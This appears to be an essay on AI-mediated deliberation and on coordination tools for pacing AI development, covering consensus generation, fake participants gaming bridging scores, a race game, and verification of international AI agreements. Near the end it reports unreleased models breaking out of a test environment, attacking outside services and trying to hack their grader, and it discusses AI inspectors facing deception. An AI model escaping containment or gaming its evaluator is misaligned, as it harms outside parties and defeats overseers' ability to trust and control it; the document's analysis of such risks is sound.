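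*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a detailed way to challenge a group statement:

1. The software divides the statement into clauses and links each clause to the comments that seem to have influenced it.
2. To test a link, it removes the comment, generates the clause again and checks whether the text changes.
3. Participants can challenge clauses that misrepresent them. Each person gets three challenges per round, or up to five if few others share their view.
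4. People have to approve the final text, and they can veto it.

Nobody has tested this procedure, and it could take a lot of work. A thousand participants could submit 3,000 challenges in one round, and somebody would have to settle them. If a model settled them, people could object to its rulings on the same grounds. Publishing a description of the system would be much easier, and *Democratic AI is Possible* provides a template with headings for human oversight and the information the system gives participants.

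Parent would avoid the problem by basing decisions on a public map of questions, proposals and arguments. AI would help people add to the map and would flag contradictions, but would not decide anything. Such maps have helped medium-sized groups when a trained person drew the map during the meeting. They worked less well when participants did their own mapping at different times, partly because some filled the map with side issues. AI might be able to replace the trained person, but it would then decide which comments count as the same argument.

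### An experiment on losing

Researchers can test for losers' consent, which is political scientists' term for people's acceptance of a decision that goes against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 people in the United States vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Every participant saw all three decisions go against them. Before each decision, about half saw a map that placed other people by an AI's estimate of how much they supported the policy, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their lives. An AI had earlier interviewed about half of all the participants for 45 minutes.

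Among people who had not given an interview, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and willingness to abide by the decision by about half as much, though the second result is less certain (p = 0.06). Among people who had given one, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and were more bothered by losing. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to a real deliberation, because people who deliberate have contributed something.

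Trust also rose even though the researchers had fixed every outcome beforehand. They chose which people appeared on the map so that average support would match the planned result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly supported it. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real but became convinced that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording played back.

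This was a reasonable way to study losing, but a dishonest organiser could use the same tool to win acceptance for a rigged result. Participants' trust in a process is therefore a good sign only if outsiders can check what the process did.

### Agreement without discussion

Several critics think that agreement loses its value if people don't reason together to reach it. Enríquez and colleagues warn that an AI that produces consensus without deliberation skips the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and binding. Parent argues that even a perfect consensus would not make people feel part of a community if software had reached it for them. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

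Other critics object to the politics of such tools. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of deliberation built into the Habermas Machine, whose training data and voting rule reflect a view of what deliberation is for. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to treating political problems as technical ones because they fear this takes the politics out of public decisions.

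The point about binding force proves less than it seems to. A referendum binds even people who never discussed the question, because everyone had an equal vote. If a group's members voted to approve an AI-written statement, they would have as much reason to accept it as they would the result of a referendum. Without that vote, the organiser has only a model's prediction that they would agree, which gives them no reason to obey the statement.

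The critics have a stronger case against calling the result deliberation. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* describes most such platforms as an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys. A good survey is still useful to a government, as long as officials don't present it as the public's considered judgment.

### Augmentation and substitution

Critics also worry that people will lose the ability to deliberate if AI does it for them. Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people who let LLMs form their opinions may become worse at reasoning independently.

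Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI can help citizens find information, express a position and understand one another, but should never replace them or judge on their behalf. They would make AI assistance optional, have people validate what it writes, and have it offer several drafts instead of one recommendation.

*Habermolt* argues instead for AI representatives, because a mediator saves work for the organiser but not for participants. Lazar and Manuali agree that voters' unwillingness to spend time on deliberation is the bigger obstacle, but they draw a different conclusion. If both are right, augmentation can't produce mass participation by itself, because most people still won't take part. AI representatives could achieve that scale, but only by dropping the discussion that made participation worthwhile.

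People who would never have attended have few deliberative skills to lose by sending an AI in their place. The greater danger is that people who would have attended will send one too. There is no direct evidence yet of how many would do so or how much skill they would lose. Using AI to assist participants rather than replace them also allows for teaching, as in the practice discussions with AI personas that Ravi and colleagues designed.

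### Discovering and generating consensus

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written and AI that generates consensus statements. They approve of the first because it shows people where they already agree, but they think the second may replace human deliberation.

One of their own examples shows how hard it is to separate discovering from generating, because it moved from one to the other in a single step. They praise a 2023 project by Konya and colleagues on the platform Remesh, which used people's votes to find responses with support across groups. According to Lazar and Manuali, an LLM then summarised those responses and wrote new policy proposals from them. Experts refined the proposals, and the public discussed and voted on them.

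Discovery also depends on the method. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that there is no collective will that exists independently of the procedure for finding it. They point out that reasonable voting rules can give different results from the same rankings, as with the nine voters in the Schulze example. (When nearly everybody agrees, of course, any sensible rule will find the agreement.)

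Revel and Pénigaud conclude that these tools should work like a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing a route. They warn that presenting a system as the perfect embodiment of the people's will would give its owner an excuse to silence opponents. Yet the tool they propose, in which an LLM helps people reflect and then writes a synthesis directly, is harder to check than the Habermas Machine. They rate its method as not interpretable and the Habermas Machine's as somewhat interpretable. This lack of interpretability is tolerable only if, as they insist, nobody uses the result to make binding decisions.

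One practical step is to record where each statement came from and who approved it. A report on a deliberation could label each statement as written by a participant, edited by a model or written by a model, and show how people voted on the exact wording. A model-written statement that 80% of a group approved after seeing alternatives has a better claim to express the group's view than a participant's own sentence that a model picked and nobody voted on.

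### The AI penalty

Many people are put off by AI before they have tried it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks in a deliberation, three done by AI and three by people. When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations), and their rating of the deliberation's quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). This "AI penalty" is therefore modest on average.

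The penalty falls mainly on people who distrust AI. Interest dropped by about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and by about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. People who saw large benefits in AI, or who thought it could have a personality or morals, showed little or no penalty. Education and income made no detectable difference to interest in taking part, so an organiser can't correct for the penalty by balancing a sample on those.

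People were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions, organised arguments or combined opinions, which are the tasks researchers consider most promising. They were much less wary of AI that checked facts.

Participants in the Habermas Machine study, by contrast, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Both findings can be right, because those participants had already agreed to take part and had read the AI's statements, while people deciding whether to accept an invitation have done neither. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked only about hypothetical events, so their study can't show how many people would actually stay away. Attitudes may also differ in other countries or have changed since.

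The penalty would matter most for an assembly on AI policy, because an AI-run event would tend to put off the people most worried about AI. Organisers could balance the membership by attitude to AI as well as by age and region, or offer some tables with a human facilitator. Hiding the use of AI would probably raise attendance, but it would give anyone who found out a good reason to reject the result.

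### Fake participants

A consultation is worth little if the participants don't exist. Enríquez and colleagues discuss critics' fear that unlimited AI-written text will make it impossible to tell real public opinion from manufactured opinion. Merely suspecting that participants are fake also does harm, and in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people who saw nothing of the other participants questioned whether the others were real.

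Bridging makes it harder to win by numbers alone, but fake participants can get around it by imitating the other side. In the earlier example of Polis's consensus score, a bypass scored 0.19 with support from 90 of the 100 people in one group and 10 of the 50 in the other. Suppose somebody adds 50 fake accounts that vote like the smaller group on everything except the bypass, which they support. If the software puts them in that group, 60 of its 100 members now support the bypass and the score rises to 0.53, so a proposal that most real members of the group dislike would look like common ground.

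According to Enríquez and colleagues, Polis and a newer platform, deliberation.io, verify people's identities while letting them take part under pseudonyms. But Polis often can't recognise people who return, so its checks can't always be strict. A lottery gives better protection, because the organiser chooses whom to invite and can give each person a single-use code.

Identity checks exclude people without documents and discourage those who fear the authorities. They can also create a database linking names to political opinions, which would be dangerous if it leaked. Tessler and colleagues list participants' privacy among the problems to solve before anyone uses the Habermas Machine in practice. A check can't show that a verified person wrote their own comment or meant it, but it does stop one person from posing as many people, which is the easiest way to distort the result.

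### Who owns the infrastructure

Private companies, including Google, own much of the technology behind AI-mediated deliberation. Lazar and Manuali note that big technology companies funded many of the projects they reviewed, but they set aside the charge of democracy-washing and judge the projects on their merits.

Parent thinks that companies' ownership of AI creates its own problems. AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check it for errors or deliberate bias. The companies also profit from selling AI for every stage of a process, including the final decision. Officials may welcome this use of AI too, if replacing independent experts makes it easier to hide the purpose of a decision.

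Enríquez and colleagues favour open-source platforms, which communities can themselves inspect, adapt and govern. One of them, Decidim, lets the organisations that use it help decide how it develops. But an open platform can still send people's comments to a closed model, whose owner could change it between consultations without telling anybody.

An organiser who downloaded a model and ran it themselves could keep the exact version, record the prompts and fix the random settings, so that outsiders could rerun the analysis and get nearly the same text. That would answer Lazar and Manuali's complaint that nobody can reproduce the result, although it wouldn't explain why the model produced those words. The training data might also remain secret, in which case outsiders would have to look for bias by testing the model.

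Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run an AI mediator. An independent election authority would be a reasonable choice where one exists, because it already counts votes for parties that don't trust each other. It would need engineers and a budget that the government couldn't cut after an unwelcome result.

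## Should AI be used to help society coordinate on the risks of AI?

Many people who work in AI fear that rival companies and governments are building powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe. Some want to use AI to help these rivals agree to slow down. An election authority could run an AI mediator for a country's own voters, but nobody has similar standing among rival AI companies or governments.

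Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made the general case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They are concerned with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition pushes AI developers to race, even if all of them would prefer to be careful.
2. AI tools could help people foresee dangers, find deals that suit everybody, and check that others keep them.
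3. Extra work could bring these tools forward, and a small speed-up could matter a lot if a protective tool then arrives before the danger it protects against.
4. Anyone can speed up a helpful tool alone, but delaying a harmful one often requires wide agreement.
5. Therefore, many more of the people trying to reduce existential risk should work on such tools.

They suggest that around 30% of people in that field should already be doing so. Their list also includes tools that tackle a danger directly, such as software that screens for dangerous viruses or automates AI safety research.

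The third premise is plausible because AI is changing quickly. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, models can handle tasks about three times as long after six months, so models would be much weaker when a tool arrived if it came six months earlier. But extra work can only shorten the delay between models becoming good enough for a tool and somebody finishing it. If only a dangerously capable model could reliably inspect a rival's data centre, no amount of preparation would make such inspections possible before dangerously capable models existed.

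The fourth premise is true of building tools. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that one team's breakthrough is enough to advance a technology, while a developer who abandons a risky project may leave it to somebody else. But using a negotiating tool still requires agreement, because the tool does nothing until at least two rivals trust it.

### A race between two developers

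The first premise can seem odd, since developers who all prefer caution could just be cautious. A small game shows why they might not be. Suppose that developers A and B each choose to be careful or to race, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B doesn't race, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B does race, A gets 1 instead of 0, so A does better by racing either way. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

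Now suppose that the developers can check on each other. If one races while the other is careful, the careful one finds out with probability p and starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. The expected payoff from racing against a careful rival is then

4(1 − p) + 1 · p = 4 − 3p

Staying careful is worth 3 to each developer, so two careful developers will both stay careful if p is greater than 1/3, which doesn't require very good checks.

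But mutual racing is still stable. If B is racing, a careful A gets 1 if it detects this and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is p. Unless detection is certain, that is less than the 1 A would get by racing from the start. Verification therefore makes an agreement possible but isn't enough to bring one about.

Better checks do reduce the trust that this requires. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability q, caution is the better choice for A when

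q > (1 − p)/(2p)

If A has a 40% chance of noticing in time that B is racing, A has to be more than 75% confident that B isn't. If that chance is 90%, about 6% confidence is enough.

A government could prevent the bad outcome by reliably imposing a penalty worth more than 1 point on any developer that raced. Each developer would then score higher by being cautious, whatever the other did. That could work for two American companies, but nobody can impose such a penalty on both the United States and China.

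These payoffs are invented, and the real race has more than two participants. A careful developer might also find out that a rival is racing when it is too late to catch up. The result also depends on the size of the prize. If a lone racer got 10 instead of 4, caution would hold only if p were above 7/9, or about 78%. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world will want nearly perfect verification.

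### Tools for finding and settling deals

In 2026, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* described several tools that AI might make possible. Coordination technology means tools that help parties find agreements, verify them and keep to them. Four of the sketches matter most for a race between developers:

| Tool | What it would do | What works now | What is missing |
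|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Interview up to 300 people, map their disagreements and propose next steps | Mediation in small groups | Reliable maps of a live argument; protection against lies and planted instructions |
| Negotiation | Let an AI delegate bargain for each side through a neutral AI mediator | Experiments and low-stakes deals | Strong security; delegates that reliably serve their side's real interests |
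| Arbitration | Read a contract and the evidence, then settle a dispute | Basic versions of most steps | Good judgement when the stakes are high; proof of neutrality |
| Confidential monitoring | Inspect one side's secrets and tell the other only whether it kept the deal | Very little | Extreme reliability against leaks and deception |

Facilitation is the closest to ready, since the Habermas Machine already does a version of it. Staff at several AI companies could use such a tool to work out which warning signs should trigger a slowdown.

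In an automated negotiation, each AI delegate first asks the person or organisation it represents what they want. It then bargains through a mediator that receives confidential information from both sides. This could uncover trades that neither side would dare to suggest. For example, one company might be willing to accept outside testing if its rival waited longer before releasing a model, but not say so for fear of looking weak.

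Secrecy doesn't stop people from lying to the mediator. Suppose a seller would accept 40, a buyer would pay 60, and the mediator splits the difference. If both are honest, the price is 50. If the seller claims to need 55, the price rises to 57.5. But if the buyer also lies and offers at most 45, the mediator finds no deal. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can entirely remove the incentive to lie without giving up many good deals. At best, the mediator can be designed so that lying rarely helps or is hard to do well.

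*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and refined instructions for AI agents that held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that stronger models got better deals than weaker ones in simulated consumer markets. If the same happened in treaty talks, the side with the weaker model would have good reason to refuse AI delegates. Giving both sides the same model would help, if they could agree on one.

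One-to-one tests can also be misleading. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a negotiator trained in isolation failed to close many of its deals once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in use didn't match its training data. A delegate that bargains well with one company could likewise do badly when five companies negotiate at once.

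Even a good agreement can lead to disputes. For example, companies that agreed to pause if a model became dangerous might disagree about whether a particular model was dangerous. In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, the AI confirms its reading of the contract with both sides, gathers evidence, considers how different reasonable people would see the case, and explains its ruling. Either side can pay a small fee to have the AI review the case again, or a larger one to involve a person.

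Forethought thinks LLMs can do basic versions of all this but can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events. It suggests having an AI decide cases alongside a normal arbitrator, whose ruling would be binding. That is a sensible test for commercial disputes. But disputes over dangerous AI models would be rare and unusual, so a good record in commercial cases wouldn't show much about how well an AI would decide them.

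### Checking a deal without revealing secrets

An AI company won't let a rival read its code to prove that it has stopped training a model. Confidential monitoring is meant to let the company prove this without giving the rival access. The two sides choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads the company's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its answers to both sides, along with how sure it is that it saw everything. The auditor's operator then deletes the data.

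*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sets out three conditions for using a model in this way. Both sides must trust the model and its ability to do the task, the model must keep no memory of what it read, and strict controls must limit what it can send out. If the model can only answer "yes" or "no", each answer can leak very little information.

The technology is a long way from meeting these conditions in a dispute between governments. In an August 2026 report on the pace of AI, the think tank IFP listed "AI inspectors" among four technologies for verifying how others use their AI chips. It judged that none was mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working in the field.

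Other checks depend much less on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one of the most practical, which is to divide a data centre's chips into pods of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between the pods. Training a very large model requires fast communication among far more chips, while answering users' questions often doesn't. Inspectors could confirm the limit using special networking equipment, visits and cameras, without reading any code. The method could hinder permitted work on images and video, and new ways of training might defeat it, but it probably needs no new technology.

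Spot checks could go further. A data centre would keep detailed records of its work, and a second data centre that both sides trusted would repeat a random sample to see whether the results matched. If an operator falsified the records of 100 jobs and inspectors repeated 1% of all jobs, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one falsified record (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), well above the one-third chance needed for caution in the game. But the second data centre has to see the code, which may be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

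Neither method can find undeclared data centres, so IFP wants US intelligence agencies to look for them using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. The first workable agreement might rely mostly on cameras, cables and spying, with AI helping to sort the information collected.

### Current proposals to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI.

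That request could cover coordination technology but doesn't mention it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The letter required only a web page, not AI. In the game, a public letter like this makes each developer think the other is more likely to be careful.

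Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, so that any promise to slow down could be verified. Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on limits. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries.

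In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of the most advanced AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain and generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

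During its 2027 G20 presidency, the British government plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, the news site Transformer reported in December 2026. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

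The main provisions of all these proposals rely on people and institutions, not on AI that negotiates, arbitrates or inspects. IFP comes closest to using such AI, but only as a plan for research. It wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium to develop verification technology, which could include AI inspectors.

How much this gap matters depends partly on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei rejects a pause and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, the United States and China need a reliable way to check on each other. If a few extra months would be enough, an American law could provide most of what is needed.

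IFP suggests an agreement that people could accept without settling such disagreements. Governments and companies would decide now which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and would move staff and computing power to safer work only if a company began such research. Someone who doubts that AI will ever get that far gives up little by promising to act if it does.

### Collusion and coups

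Tools that help rivals keep a safety agreement could also help them fix prices. The two are already hard to tell apart under competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause in AI development looks like such an agreement. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that the companies made a deal.

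Safety might not be an acceptable defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected an American engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. An AI monitor could therefore make a pause both more reliable and legally riskier. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It would also let elected representatives, rather than companies, decide when a pause was justified.

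Worse, a small group could use confidential tools to plan a coup. Forethought takes this seriously but argues that the benefits could be very large, that somebody will probably build the tools anyway, and that some versions, such as open facilitation, are hard to misuse.

The second reply is better used as an argument for working on safeguards. It doesn't support building the tools sooner, because that would bring the harms forward along with the benefits. Forethought also points out that small groups with clear interests already find it easy to organise, which suggests large groups have more to gain. But it expects wealthy users to benefit most at first, because running these tools could take a lot of computing power.

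One safeguard would be to publish every agreement and every question a monitor may ask, while keeping the inspected data secret. This would prevent people from using such agreements to plan a coup, while still allowing arms treaties.

### Commitments that are hard to undo

A tool that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. Forethought warns that rivals could race to extort one another by committing to carry out their threats. It also warns of lock-in, in which humanity binds itself to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well. For example, a 2027 treaty might permanently ban a kind of research that later turns out to be the safest.

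Expiry dates would reduce this danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, and hardware whose rules an international authority could update. But a short agreement is less reassuring, since each side may prepare to start racing the day it ends. Whoever renewed the licences could also switch off another country's chips, so governments would probably insist on controlling renewals jointly. The hardware would also take years to develop.

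### Could the tools speed up AI in general?

Better AI tools for coordination could speed up the AI race they are supposed to slow. Forethought replies that negotiation tools are far from the core of AI progress. They might speed up that progress by attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but either effect would probably be small.

This reply is weaker for an AI inspector, which has to investigate a large organisation for a long time, notice deception and resist manipulation. Those abilities would be useful in almost any AI agent, so research on them could easily spread to other agents. Forethought accepts that in such cases one has to weigh the benefit of having the tool early against the downside of faster progress.

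Companies may also build the profitable tools without encouragement. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, but not for enough confidential monitoring, which is expensive to develop and benefits everyone. Philanthropists and governments would therefore achieve more by funding monitoring than by funding another negotiation app.

### Trusting AI to judge AI

In July 2026, a group of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance, according to Amodei. An AI inspector might face similar attacks from the models it inspected, and if it were a similar model, it might share their faults. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current designs for checking chips are unlikely to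 withstand a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people).

The sides could reduce the risk by using an older model that both had studied and asking it only narrow questions. They could also plant violations to test whether the model finds them. IFP proposes a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about their computers and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that others cheated. That would be a much harder test than a benchmark, because the cheaters would adapt.

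False alarms also matter. If an AI inspected 50 data centres every month and wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, it would make about six false accusations a year. Any of them could restart the race if a government acted on it immediately. People could investigate six accusations a year, so the AI would not need to make the final decision. Anthropic could test an AI auditor alongside the evaluators it now works with, by having it answer the same questions from the same records and publishing how often its answers matched theirs.

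### Is lack of will the real obstacle?

The most serious doubt about coordination technology is that developers and governments may not want to coordinate. If they would reject every deal, a better negotiator can't help them reach one. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and no company did. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

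Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The game supports this, since verification alone doesn't remove the bad outcome but a penalty does.

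Amodei hopes that competition can reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies often become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei also admits that leading on safety by staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

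Within the United States, the obstacle seems to be mainly political. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today, without new technology. Congress could pass such rules if it wanted to, and its position may change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the change in control to shape the next round of AI rules.

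Between countries, the will to make a deal is harder to separate from the ability to verify it, since a government may refuse a deal because it can't tell whether the other side would keep it. IFP points to nuclear arms control, where countries often wouldn't enter an agreement until they had a way to verify it. Without better technology, a deal on AI would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, which few governments would accept.

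Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That promise commits it to little while nobody can verify a pause. If somebody built a trusted way to verify one, Anthropic would have to follow through or explain why not, and its rivals would lose one of their best excuses for racing.
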